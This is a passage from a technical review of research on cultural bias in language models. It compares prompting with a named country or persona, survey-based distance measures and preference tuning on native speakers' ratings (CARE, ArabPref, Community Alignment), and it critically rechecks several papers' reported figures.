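These percentages are not comparable with Tao's higher ones, because Wedgwood and colleagues compare one answer from the model with a country's whole spread of answers, so even the best single answer leaves a gap. Comparisons within the table are safer, and they show that the prompt's wording makes a large difference. GPT-5.4 removed more than twice as much of the gap when asked to predict a person's answer as when asked to play that person. Gemini's figure for prediction is less certain because the model gave no usable answer to 21% of the questions.

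The best results again came from countries far from the default. When the models made predictions, Jordan improved most for three of the four. GPT-5.4 improved only slightly for Great Britain, Canada and the United States, and Qwen's answers moved away from all three. Religion was the easiest subject for every model, while democracy and trust in institutions were hard. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated Indians' reported trust in institutions and missed the high trust that people in China report. The models' predictions seem to reflect that Egyptians are more religious than Canadians, but little of what distinguishes Canadians from Americans.

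When the prompt names the country, the choice between the leading companies' models may not matter much. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) placed Claude, Gemini and GPT models on the cultural map for 40 countries. With the country named, the models' average distances from the human answers differed by at most 0.04 units.

Results on another survey are more mixed. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave Hofstede's 24 questions to eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Each model completed the survey 50 times with no country named in the prompt and 50 times for each of six countries. Their measure adds up the differences between the model's and the country's scores on Hofstede's six dimensions. Seven of the eight models came closer to the six countries overall, with reported improvements of 17% for GPT-5 and 13% for Claude Opus 4. Llama 3.1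 ended up 27% further away. The paper reports a 30.87% improvement for DeepSeek-V3.1, but its own totals, 1,037.01 before and 792.42 after, give 23.6%. The larger figure comes from dividing by the second total. If the other reported improvements contain the same error, they are also slightly too high.

The total distance across the models fell by 22% for India, 19% for Japan, 17% for China and 13% for the United States, but rose by 4% for Iran and 14% for France. When Luther and Brown told the models to answer as French people would, all eight answered more like Americans than like the French.

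The French result resembles the Finnish one, but Hofstede's scores are a shaky basis for measuring distance. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) notes that each published country score includes an unreported constant, so model and country scores do not share a zero point. Luther and Brown chose constants that put the middle of their models' range at 50. Different constants would change the distances and could change which country a model appears to resemble. Many of the differences also depend on very few answers, because the average answer to 10 of the 24 questions hardly varied across models and countries.

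### Moving closer and moving in the right direction

The distance between a model's answers and a country's can also fall while the model gets something more wrong. *Prompt and Prejudice* (Rajesh, 2026), a Princeton thesis covering eight models and eight countries, measured both how far the models' answers ended up from the country's and whether they had moved in the right direction. Naming the country often reduced the distance, but the two measures did not always agree.

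In an invented example, a model starts at (2, 0) on the map and the country is at (0, 1). After the prompt names the country, the model moves to (0.5, −0.5). The distance falls from 2.24 to 1.58, an improvement of 29%, because the error on the first axis shrinks from 2 to 0.5. But the country is more secular than the model's default, and the model becomes more traditional, so its error on that axis grows from 1 to 1.5. The overall improvement hides this mistake, which could easily happen if a model treats every non-Western country as traditional.

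Some models answer with caricatures. In the experiments for *LLMs and Cultural Values*, when Llama answered as a Russian, it began several answers with "Comrade". Gemini, asked about an ideal job as a Dutch person, described leading bicycle tours past windmills, tulip fields and cheese factories.

More detail in the prompt sometimes helps. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a basic and a more advanced prompt, using dilemmas in which the model had to choose a course of action. The advanced prompt worked better, especially for Vietnam and India, but prompting did not significantly reduce the distance for Llama. When the researchers asked the survey questions directly, the advanced prompt raised Llama's refusal rate from 10% to 30%.

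The evidence on Llama is contradictory. Llama had the largest improvement from a hand-written prompt in Eren's tests, got worse in Luther and Brown's, and did not clearly change in this one. The tests used different versions of Llama and different surveys, so a developer could not safely assume that any of these results would hold for a new Llama model.

Describing a person's values in the prompt seems to work better than listing their demographics. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that models simulated survey answers with smaller errors when given descriptions of people's values than when given their age, gender, education or nationality. Adding nationality helped a lot when the prompt contained only demographic facts, but only modestly when the prompt already described the person's values. However, this method requires knowing those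 values first.

### Everyday choices

Opinion surveys may make prompting look more effective than it is for ordinary requests. *DiSCo* (Arora, Saraogi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 304 questions about food, family and leisure, taken from BLEnD with the country removed. Each question offers one answer from each of four places, out of 12 in total. None of the answers is wrong, so the test measures which place's answer the model prefers.

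When the prompt did not mention a place, the British and American options together received about 35% of the choices, adjusted for how often each place's options appeared. Ethiopia and Northern Nigeria received 3% each, while an equal split would have given every place 8.3%. When the prompt gave the user's location, the models chose that place's option 43% to 57% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Adding that the user wanted something familiar and locally appropriate raised this to between 50% and 66%. The lowest rates with this stronger prompt, averaged across the models, were 41% for Northern Nigeria, 49% for Ethiopia and 55% for the Indian state of Assam.

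Arora and colleagues conclude that the places the models favour least by default also gain least from prompting. In their results, the gain from naming the location was 25 to 41 percentage points for these three places, depending on the model, and 44 to 58 points for the United Kingdom. They report that the stronger prompt widened the gap between favoured and neglected places for all six models.

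However, these gains appear to mix two scales. Each gain is the rate at which a model chose the named place's option, minus the place's default rate. The model chose from four options, so chance for the first rate is 25%. The default rate seems to be a share among all 12 places, where chance is 8.3%. The published numbers are hard to explain otherwise. GPT-5.4 Nano chose the named place's option 42.5% of the time, so if the default rate were also out of four options, and therefore averaged 25%, the model's average gain would be about 17.5 points. Yet the smallest gain reported for any of the three weakest places, with any model, is 25 points.

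Multiplying the default shares by three puts them roughly on the scale of four options. The table compares these multiplied shares with the results of the stronger prompt.

| Place | Chosen by default when on offer | Chosen with the stronger prompt | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Nigeria | 9% | 41% | 32 |
| Ethiopia | 9% | 49% | 40 |
| Assam | 14% | 55% | 41 |
| Average of all 12 | 25% | 60% | 35 |

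On this estimate, the three places gained about as much as the average place. By the same conversion, the models already chose the British option about 55% of the time, so it could not have gained more than 45 points. The reported widening of the gap probably has the same cause. The finding that the neglected places still had the lowest rates after prompting does hold up. A Northern Nigerian user who gave a location and asked for something local would have received the Northern Nigerian option less than half the time.

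That is still a much weaker result than GPT-4o's for Jordan, where naming the country removed 91% of the distance. The two can both be true for several reasons:

- The tasks need different knowledge. A model can get close to Jordan on the map by giving more religious and traditional answers to ten broad questions. To choose the right snack for a child in Northern Nigeria, it has to know a particular fact.
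- Distance rewards a partial correction, and a choice among four options does not. A model that moves most of the way toward Jordan gets most of the credit. A model that rejects the British snack and picks the Indonesian one gets none.
- On the map, a country that starts far from the default has the most room to improve. A low starting point in *DiSCo* gives a place room too, but the model can use that room only if it recognises the local option.
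- Arora and colleagues used several small models, such as GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3 8B. Their two most responsive models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B, chose the named place's option 66% of the time.

BLEnD's questions also suit Northern Nigeria poorly, and an answer option that came from one place may be ordinary in another. Some of the answers still counted as errors with the stronger prompt are therefore ones a local person would accept.

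Arora and colleagues also gave the models a short cultural fact about each of the four options, without saying where the user lived. The models' preferences hardly changed. The researchers take this as a sign of how deeply rooted the preferences are. But the prompt gave the models no reason to favour one place, so the result shows only that such facts do not by themselves make a model spread its choices more evenly.

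### Prompting in the local language

One might expect a question in Chinese to bring out more Chinese answers. It does, somewhat, but naming the country in English works better. Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, gave Hofstede's survey to six models from OpenAI and DeepSeek and measured the total distance from China's scores:

| Prompt | Total distance from China | Reduction |
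|---|---|---|
| English, no country | 1,349.75 | – |
| Chinese, no country | 1,145.25 | 15.2% |
| Chinese, told to answer as a Chinese person | 1,059.00 | 21.5% |
| English, told to answer as a Chinese person | 947.75 | 29.8% |

The problem with Hofstede's constants applies here too, but *LLMs and Cultural Values* avoids it by using correlations, which a constant does not affect. They measure whether a model ranks and spaces countries as the human data do. The researchers asked ten models 63 questions from Hofstede's survey and the World Values Survey in 11 languages, and native speakers corrected the translations. On individualism, the average correlation with the human scores was 0.36 when only the language changed, 0.59 when the prompt also named the nationality, and 0.78 when the prompt named the nationality in English. On indulgence, the correlations were 0.02, 0.35 and 0.66. Across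 all the questions, combining the local language with the nationality was no better than naming the nationality in English.

Even the best of these prompts had almost no effect on some subjects. On whether homosexuality is justifiable, people's average answers varied from country to country about twice as much, relative to the mean, as the models' answers did when the prompt named the nationality in English. The models tended to give tolerant answers for nearly every country.

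Wedgwood's results for GPT-5.4, Claude and Qwen also suggest that changing only the prompt's language does little to match a country's values, or makes the match slightly worse. Language is a poor signal of country because Arabic, Spanish and English are each spoken in many countries. Tao and colleagues add that many people have to write in English at work but still want to express their own values.

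### Having several cultures debate an answer

Sometimes a developer doesn't know the user's country, or wants an answer that suits readers in many countries. Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate*, had one model play five people, one each from the West, East Asia, Africa, the Middle East and South Asia. Each person answered the question, read the others' answers and revised their own to look for common ground. The model then wrote a summary. This method takes 11 calls to the model instead of the usual one.

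One study tested debate with cultural roles on 100 everyday questions in English and 100 in Chinese, and asked other models whether each answer leaned toward a particular culture. With GPT-4o in English, the share of answers without a lean rose from 47.6% to 57.6%, averaged over eight judges. When a panel of judges with different cultural personas voted, the share rose from 69% to 86%. An ordinary debate without cultural roles did worse than a direct answer, so the roles seem to matter.

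The size of the improvement is very uncertain because the judges disagreed widely. One judge rated 10% of GPT-4o's direct answers as having no lean, and another rated 99% that way. Most of the average improvement came from three judges, and the largest rise, from 60% to 94%, came from GPT-4o judging its own debate. DeepSeek-R1 rated the answers as worse after the debate. Tan and colleagues also found that asking in Chinese shifted the lean toward East Asia rather than removing it. Their method is designed to produce neutral answers, so even a perfect score would not mean that a Jordanian user gets a Jordanian answer.

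### When nobody names the country

All these methods except the debate and the change of language need someone to write the country into the prompt. Users can do this themselves, but they first have to know that the model leans towards the views of other countries. The most natural wording is also one of the weakest. In Wedgwood's test, telling GPT-5.4 "I am from" a country removed only 2% of the gap, a tenth of what asking for a prediction removed. This may be reasonable, since people who say where they are from have not asked the model to adopt their compatriots' opinions. But someone who wants help with a letter of condolence is unlikely to ask the model to predict how a typical Jordanian would write it.

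A company that builds an application can name the country in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. Luther and Brown favour this approach because it is cheap and users don't have to do anything. It looks worthwhile for practical choices, since in *DiSCo* a single line with the user's location raised the average rate of local choices from about 25% to 51%. It is riskier for values, because the company would be assigning opinions to people based on where they live, which Dao-Sy and colleagues advise against, and in some countries they would be the wrong ones.

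Weaker hints, such as a name or an occupation, also change models' answers, but they are poor substitutes for naming the country. Rajesh found that a person's name changed the answers less reliably than naming a country did. *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (Eren, Brennen and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models with prompts that gave one of 234 occupations and no country. The answers shifted with the occupation, and those for auditors and risk analysts became more secular. But for most occupations, the answers stayed in the Western part of the map, around Protestant Europe. Even the answers for jobs in religion and theology, which moved toward traditional values, ended up closest to those of the English-speaking countries.

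## Ratings by native speakers as training data

Preference tuning changes a model's weights, so it could help users even when they don't name their country in the prompt, provided the raters know the culture. In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) tuned four small models on ratings they collected from Chinese, Arabic and Japanese speakers. All four got better at answering questions about the three cultures, mostly by a few tenths of a point on a 10-point scale.

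### The questions and the raters

CARE has 3,490 questions in five categories: cultural entities, opinions, social norms, commonsense and literacy. One is whether Chinese people like stinky tofu, and another is whether the time on a Chinese cinema ticket is when the film starts or when the trailers start. Some questions come from earlier datasets, and native speakers wrote the rest. CARE also has about 31,700 rated responses, or nine per question.

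A handful of people did the rating for each language. The Chinese and Arabic raters were university students, and the Japanese raters were workers with degrees and experience abroad, so the ratings reflect the judgment of a narrow, educated group. Guo and colleagues report high agreement among the raters, but their choice of questions made agreement easier. They left out divisive topics, such as whether security concerns about the niqab are exaggerated, and a good answer to the stinky tofu question is that some people like it and many don't. CARE therefore deals mainly with missing knowledge and much less with mismatched values.

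Native speakers are useful here partly because local customs are hard to look up. Guo and colleagues searched Google for each question and scored the best of the top ten pages. For questions on Chinese social norms, the best pages averaged 2.69 out of 10, although native speakers knew the answers to 96% of these questions without checking. Searches in English found better pages on norms and commonsense than searches in the local language, probably because locals see no reason to write such things down.

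Other parts of CARE are hard even for native speakers, who could immediately answer 71% of the Chinese questions, 74% of the Arab ones and 63% of the Japanese ones, but only 20% of the Arab literacy questions. A model with a perfect score would therefore know much more than an ordinary resident.

### From ratings to a trained model

One question in CARE asks what the word *laowai* means when Chinese people use it for foreigners. Models often call it disrespectful, although it is usually neutral. In an invented example, native speakers give 9 to a response that explains the neutral meaning, 5 to one that calls the word slightly rude, and 2 to one that calls it an insult. Guo and colleagues pair the highest-rated response with the lowest-rated one for training, so the response rated 9 becomes the preferred answer, the one rated 2 becomes the rejected answer, and the one rated 5 is not used.

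Direct preference optimization (DPO) then adjusts the model to reduce this quantity, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(p(A) ÷ p₀(A)) − log(p(B) ÷ p₀(B)) ] )

A is the preferred answer and B is the rejected one. The model in training produces them with probabilities p(A) and p(B), and the frozen copy with p₀(A) and p₀(B). The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy.

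At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log(0.5), or 0.693. If training makes the neutral explanation of *laowai* twice as likely as before and the insult half as likely, the difference in the square brackets is log 2 − log ½ = 1.386. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the loss falls to 0.626. The training signal weakens as this difference grows.

The formula contains no ratings, so a pair rated 9 and 8 would have the same effect as the pair rated 9 and 2. The training therefore discards much of what the raters expressed. If a model has never learned what a dish or custom is, making a good answer somewhat more likely may also not be enough for the model to produce it.

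### How much the scores rose

The four models have 7 to 9 billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored their answers from 1 to 10 by comparing them with a reference answer. Each cell shows the average score before and after DPO on CARE.

| Model | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 6.49 → 6.90 | 5.33 → 5.85 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.29 → 7.61 | 4.62 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.98 |
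| Llama3.1-8B | 3.78 → 4.89 | 3.30 → 3.87 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.39 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

All twelve scores rose, with a median gain of 0.37 points. Guo and colleagues describe the improvement as up to 29%, which is Llama's gain of 1.10 points in Chinese divided by its starting score of 3.78. That gain closed 18% of the gap between Llama's starting score and a perfect 10. Gemma's gain in Arabic closed 11% of its gap, and Mistral's in Chinese closed 1%. The average across all twelve scores was about 7%.

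Guo and colleagues also tried two alternatives to DPO on the same ratings: KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad, and SimPO, which drops the frozen copy. They conclude that the three methods work about equally well, with average gains of 0.43 points for KTO, 0.38 for DPO and 0.25 for SimPO. The choice of method mattered more for some individual results. Gemma's Arabic score rose to 5.85 with DPO and to 6.39 with KTO, a difference larger than ten of the twelve gains in the table.

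Supervised fine-tuning on CARE's question-and-answer data did much worse. It lowered seven of the twelve scores, and Qwen's Chinese score fell from 7.29 to 5.40. Training Qwen to copy reference answers apparently damaged behavior that its developers had already trained well.

### Whether prior knowledge decides the gain

Guo and colleagues conclude that models gain more from tuning when they start with fairly good knowledge of a culture. Their best evidence comes from individual categories, where Mistral did not improve on Chinese entities (starting score 3.03) or Chinese literacy (2.43), and Qwen did not improve on Arab entities. They also attribute the small Japanese gains to the models' limited exposure to Japanese culture, which further pretraining on Japanese text, as in the Swallow models, is meant to increase.

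The averages support this conclusion only partly. Llama started with low scores in all three languages and gained the most in each. Across the twelve combinations of model and language, the correlation between the starting score and the gain in points is about 0.1. It rises to about 0.5 if the gain is measured as a share of the distance to 10, which accounts for the smaller room for improvement in a model that starts at 7.29. Both correlations are uncertain because they come from only four models.

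Tuning seems to do little for a model that knows almost nothing about a subject, but past some threshold of knowledge, knowing more doesn't reliably bring a larger gain. If so, tuning is weakest for the cultures that models know least, which would make it a poor tool for narrowing the gap between well-served and badly served populations, even when it raises the average.

### How much of the gain is about culture

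Any preference tuning can make answers clearer and more complete, and a judge may reward that. Guo and colleagues therefore repeated the tuning with UltraFeedback and OpenOrca, two general-purpose sets of preference pairs that others had translated from English. These sets have 1,700 to 12,900 pairs per language, 3 to 17 times as many as CARE, so CARE must have supplied roughly 700 per language.

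Models scored higher with CARE, the smaller set, in 19 of 20 comparisons. The exception was Llama in Arabic, which scored 3.88 with UltraFeedback and 3.87 with CARE, effectively a tie. Scores were also close for Qwen in Chinese (7.55 with UltraFeedback, 7.61 with CARE) and Gemma in Arabic (5.77 and 5.85).

Cultural data had a much larger advantage over general-purpose data in Chinese than in Arabic. In Arabic, the general-purpose set UltraFeedback raised the four models' scores by an average of 0.34 points, three quarters of the 0.45 gained with CARE. In Chinese, UltraFeedback added less than 0.1 and CARE added 0.48. OpenOrca slightly lowered the average score across the three languages. The comparison can't isolate the effect of cultural content, because CARE's data, unlike the other sets, were rated by people and weren't translated from English.

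Guo and colleagues came closer to isolating it in another experiment, where they tuned Llama on 675 pairs in Chinese and, separately, on 547 pairs in Arabic. In each language they compared tuning on pairs about the native culture, pairs about foreign cultures, and an equal mix. The table shows the scores on questions about the native culture, with the untuned scores from the main experiment for comparison.

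| Training pairs | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.78 | 3.30 |
| Foreign cultures only | 4.69 | 2.98 |
| Native culture only | 4.87 | 3.51 |
| Half and half | 4.94 | 3.54 |

In Chinese, where the study found its largest gain, pairs unrelated to China produced about five sixths of the improvement. Most of that gain therefore seems to come from something other than cultural content, perhaps from learning how to write a good answer in Chinese. In Arabic, foreign pairs made the model worse and native pairs improved it, as one would expect if cultural content mattered.

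Guo and colleagues recommend mixing native and foreign examples, because the mix scored highest in both languages. But its lead over native examples alone was only 0.07 points in Chinese and 0.03 in Arabic, which is too small to support the advice. In Arabic, the model tuned on foreign cultures unexpectedly scored lower on questions about foreign cultures (2.71) than the model tuned on Arab culture did (3.40), which suggests that the experiment is quite noisy.

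Preference signals can also come from the model itself instead of human raters. MAPO, which uses such signals, beat DPO on CARE in three of twelve comparisons, including Llama in Arabic (4.11 against 3.87) and Japanese (3.29 against 3.11), but did worse in the other nine.

### How much data it takes

Guo and colleagues tuned six Qwen and Gemma models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the Chinese pairs. Tuning on a quarter of the pairs, which is about 175 if the full set has about 700, raised scores, especially for the smaller models. More data generally raised them further.

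That is very little data for a measurable change, and a university group could use the method. It also fits the result with foreign pairs. Two hundred examples can cover only a tiny part of Chinese culture, so a model that improves after seeing them has probably learned a better way of answering or started to use knowledge it already had.

### Prompts and larger models

Two cheaper or simpler options did surprisingly well in the same study. One was a better prompt, which told the model either to play a role or to reason step by step before answering. The other was a larger model without cultural tuning. The table compares them on Chinese culture.

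| Model family | Untuned | Tuned on CARE | Untuned, role-play prompt | Untuned, step-by-step prompt | Larger untuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 6.49 | 6.90 | 6.40 | 6.08 | 6.97 (27B) |
| Qwen | 7.29 | 7.61 | 7.94 | 7.67 | 8.61 (72B) |
| Llama | 3.78 | 4.89 | 4.09 | 3.89 | 6.69 (70B) |
| Mistral | 3.53 | 3.61 | 3.53 | 4.37 | 8.01 (Mistral-Large) |

For Qwen, the role-play prompt alone raised the score twice as much as tuning did. Combining the two gave 7.88, slightly less than the prompt alone, so tuning added nothing to the prompt. Across the three languages, at least one of the two prompts beat tuning in 5 of the 12 cells, although choosing the better prompt after seeing the results biases this comparison in favor of prompting.

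Prompts were less dependable than tuning, however. The role-play prompt lowered Gemma's Arabic score from 5.33 to 4.07, while tuning never lowered a score with the ordinary prompt. Adding tuning to a prompt raised the score in 9 of 12 cells with role-play and in 9 of 12 with step-by-step reasoning. The results support using both, and trying the prompt first because it takes almost no effort.

In every family and all three languages, the larger untuned model scored higher than the tuned small one. Moving to the larger model raised the score by 2.6 points on average, nearly seven times the average gain from tuning. Tuning nearly made up the difference only for Gemma in Chinese. Llama's larger model is a slightly newer version (3.3 instead of 3.1), so size does not explain the whole difference in that family.

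Tuning on a few hundred ratings brings a real improvement for the many organisations that can't run a 70-billion-parameter model. The study doesn't show whether such ratings would help larger models, because Guo and colleagues tuned nothing above 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o already scored 8.73 in Chinese, 8.05 in Arabic and 8.27 in Japanese, so it had much less room to improve.

### The judge

All these scores depend on GPT-4o. Guo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between its ratings and those of native speakers. That is high enough to show that GPT-4o can tell good answers from bad ones, but differences of a few tenths of a point are less reliable.

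Random error is a modest problem. The published percentages for human knowledge appear to be based on 30 questions per category, which would make about 150 test questions per culture. If tuning typically raised or lowered an individual answer's score by 2 points, the average change would have a standard error of 2 ÷ √150, or 0.16 points. Llama's gain in Chinese would be far larger than that. Gains of 0.2 points or less, including three of the four in Japanese, could be due to chance.

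A systematic preference is more worrying because adding questions would not remove it. Two sets of ratings can correlate highly even if one is consistently higher for longer or more polished answers, and tuning may well teach a model to write such answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models as judges on questions from ten cultures in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*. GPT-4o picked the culturally appropriate response out of four an average of 72% of the time, and 68% of the time in Arabic, compared with 25% for guessing. Most of the automatic judges they examined responded more to surface features, such as the language or an explicit cultural label, than to the cultural content.

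Grading was easier for GPT-4o in CARE because it could see a human reference answer. It also graded its own answers when Guo and colleagues tested the large models. Any bias towards its own answers cannot have been overwhelming, since it scored DeepSeek-v3 higher than itself in both Chinese and Japanese. The comparison between small and large open-weight models doesn't include GPT-4o's answers.

### Tests outside CARE

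BLEnD and INCLUDE, the local test suites described earlier, offer a check that does not rely on a judge's opinion. Guo and colleagues used BLEnD's short-answer questions in Chinese and Arabic, and INCLUDE's multiple-choice exam questions in all three languages. They did not use questions from either suite for tuning.

In Chinese, all eight results improved, by 0.2 to 4.3 percentage points and by 1.7 on average. In Japanese, the four results on INCLUDE improved by 0.2 to 1.2 points. The Arabic results were mixed. Three of the eight fell, one by 6.1 points, and the average fell by about half a point. Guo and colleagues identify the Arabic part of INCLUDE as the exception to the general improvement.

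The Chinese results show that tuning improved more than GPT-4o's ratings, although the gains are small. The Arabic results are harder to explain, because all four models had improved on CARE's own Arabic questions. General-purpose data produced most of that improvement too, so the models may have learned to write better Arabic answers without learning more about Arab culture. Better writing alone would not raise their scores on INCLUDE's exam questions.

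Guo and colleagues found that tuning did not reduce the models' overall abilities on general language benchmarks, unlike the survey training by Adilazuarda and colleagues. Their tuning had less opportunity to do damage because it used only a few hundred preference pairs and a frozen copy of the original model to limit how far the tuned model drifted from it.

### A second test in Arabic

In *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences*, Liang, Orel and colleagues (2026) reused CARE's Arabic ratings and compared them with a much larger set of their own, ArabPref. ArabPref has 31,060 training pairs, each contrasting a preferred behaviour with a discouraged one. Half are in English and half in Modern Standard Arabic, and they cover topics such as greetings, alcohol and business dress in all 22 Arab League countries.

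The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote these pairs from sources such as travel blogs, embassy advice and an online collection of cultural descriptions. Native speakers checked the test questions but not the training pairs. They rejected 15% of the English test pairs, so a similar share of the training pairs may be wrong.

Liang and colleagues tuned Llama, Qwen and Jais (a model built for Arabic), each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They had GPT-4o rate free-form answers from 1 to 5 and also tested models on 992 multiple-choice questions in each language. The table gives the Arabic results of tuning with DPO for the two models that took both tests.

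| Training data | Qwen, cultural rating | Qwen, multiple choice | Jais, cultural rating | Jais, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 57.6% | 3.40 | 39.4% |
| CARE | 4.21 | 57.6% | 3.36 | 45.6% |
| ArabPref | 4.01 | 58.0% | 4.24 | 40.2% |
| Both | 4.27 | 58.7% | 4.28 | 43.1% |

The two measures gave different results for CARE. Qwen's free answers improved while its multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same, whereas Jais's multiple-choice accuracy improved and its free answers did not. A developer who ran only one of the tests would have concluded that the data helped only one of the models. GPT-4o's ratings also matched human ratings less closely than in CARE, with a rank correlation of just over 0.60.

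Even the 6.2-point gain for Jais is uncertain. In a separate comparison of model sizes, Liang and colleagues report 49.2% accuracy in Arabic for the 7-billion-parameter Jais model, not 39.4%. If the higher figure applies to the same version of the model, tuning on CARE lowered its accuracy.

More data did not reliably help. Adding ArabPref's tens of thousands of pairs to CARE raised Jais's rating by almost one point but lowered its multiple-choice accuracy from 45.6% to 43.1%. For Qwen, the best combination raised multiple-choice accuracy by 1.1 percentage points, less than the sampling error of about 1.6 points for a test of this length.

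Larger untuned models again scored well above the tuned ones. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered 71.4% of the Arabic multiple-choice questions correctly, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 75.9%, compared with 58.7% for the best tuned model. The difference was smaller on free answers. The tuned Jais model had a cultural rating of 4.28 with DPO and 4.42 with supervised fine-tuning on both datasets, compared with 4.87 for Claude Sonnet 4.

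Supervised fine-tuning thus helped Jais, although it had damaged Qwen in Guo's Chinese test. *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness* (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA, Mistral and DeepSeek models on Arabic, Chinese and Japanese data, and looked for properties of a dataset that predict whether it improves a model's cultural performance. The useful properties differed by language and model family. A developer would therefore have to test a set of ratings on the particular model and language before relying on it.

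## Collecting preferences from thousands of people in several countries

CARE's ratings came from a handful of people per language. Zhang and colleagues at Meta surveyed 15,000 people and concluded that the number of raters matters less than which answers they see. They then collected a large public dataset, Community Alignment, designed around that finding.

### What people chose and what the models wrote

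The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each of the five countries. Each person saw 20 of the 60 prompts, with four answers to each. The prompts were ordinary requests, such as for a list of productivity hacks or advice on talking to one's mother. One answer was the normal reply of Meta's Llama 3.3. The researchers picked the other three by hand from answers Llama had written to reflect different values, one from each end of a scale and a balanced one. For 70% of the prompts, the scale was one of the two axes of the cultural map.

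A choice scored 1 if the answer was secular-rational or self-expressive, 0.5 if it was balanced, and 0 if it expressed traditional or survival values. Each person's score on an axis was the average of their choices. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored the 21 models' replies in the same way, by comparing them with the balanced answer. The researchers then took the lowest model score on each axis. The 41% match mentioned earlier is the share of people who scored at least that high on both axes.

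That calculation probably overstates the mismatch, because the 41% covers only the cases in which people passed over Llama's normal reply. People chose the normal reply 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with 25% for random choice. Zhang and colleagues had a good reason to leave these cases out. The normal reply usually leaned toward secular or self-expression values, so many people had two answers of that kind to choose from.

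The other problem is that each person's score is based on very few choices. Someone who saw 20 prompts would have seen about seven for each axis, and three or four would remain after the normal replies were dropped. If people picked at random among the three other answers on four prompts, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the variation among people is therefore noise, while the models' scores are averages over many more prompts.

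The models still showed a clear lean in English, and making their word choice more or less random did not reliably change it. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi.

The survey also weakens the case for building a separate model for each country, because preferences varied widely within each of the five countries, and in much the same way. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because the prompts were everyday and non-political. If so, the large differences between countries on questions about God or abortion don't carry over to a request for travel tips. The one clear difference between countries was that Americans chose Llama's normal reply much more often than Indians did. Values may explain this, but so may the quality of the Hindi translations, which half of the Indian participants read.

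### Why asking more people is not enough

Developers usually collect preferences by drawing several answers from a model independently and asking people to choose one. Zhang and colleagues' example of a grieving user shows how this can fail:

1. The user writes "I'm struggling with a loss," and the raters include both religious and secular people.
2. The model nearly always gives secular replies, so all four candidates say something like "healing takes time".
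3. A religious rater picks the warmest or best-written of the four. A secular rater may well pick the same one.
4. In preference tuning, the model learns to write warmer or clearer secular replies, because that is the only difference between the candidates.
5. If the developer hires ten times as many raters, the model gets ten times as many comparisons between secular replies.

To measure how often this happens, the researchers drew sets of four answers to the everyday prompts. On average across the models, only 15% of the sets contained at least one answer with traditional values, and 30% contained at least one with survival values.

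If every answer had the same independent chance of being traditional, a chance of about 4% would produce this result, since 1 − 0.96⁴ = 0.15. A rater would then have to read more than 20 answers to have a 60% chance of seeing a traditional one.

More raters help a little because they produce more useful comparisons, but these still come from only 15% of the sets. For some prompts, the model may never produce a religious answer.

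### Asking one model for four different answers

Zhang and colleagues solve this by asking one model to write all four answers together, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." Each answer can depend on the earlier ones, so a secular first answer makes another secular answer less likely. They call this negatively correlated sampling.

One of their prompts is "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" When they drew four answers from GPT-4o independently, all four agreed in a friendly way and asked what was on the user's mind. When GPT-4o wrote the four answers together, one said that people sometimes need a break, another offered to talk through the unfinished task, a third warned that chatting could be another way to delay, and the fourth said that life isn't all about productivity.

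With this instruction, which mentions neither value, the share of sets containing a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share containing a survival-oriented answer rose from 30% to 53%. The models evidently could write such answers but rarely did so by default.

The researchers then tested whether more varied answers make preferences easier to learn. They took 5,463 training prompts from PRISM, an earlier preference dataset, and prepared three sets of candidate answers. For each of the four ends of the map's axes, GPT-4o simulated a rater who always prefers the answer closest to that end. The researchers trained Llama models on these choices, and GPT-4o judged whether the trained model or the original expressed the value at that end more strongly. The table gives the trained model's win rates for the 8-billion-parameter Llama after supervised fine-tuning and DPO, where 50% means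 that training had no measured effect.

| Value the judge preferred | Llama's answers, drawn independently | PRISM's answers from 21 models | Llama's answers, written together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

Answers from 21 models were barely better training material than answers from one, because the models resemble each other so closely. This comparison is imperfect because PRISM's answers came from 2023 models and were much shorter. Comparing the first and last columns is fairer because the same model wrote both sets of answers.

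The paper summarises the improvement as a rise from near chance to around 70–90%. This holds for most of the 24 combinations of fine-tuning method, model size and value, but six stayed below 65%. Five of those were for secular-rational values, where the original model probably had little room to improve. Showing the model ten examples in the prompt instead of training it worked much less well. With that method, the small Llama became slightly less survival-oriented than the original (a 43% win rate).

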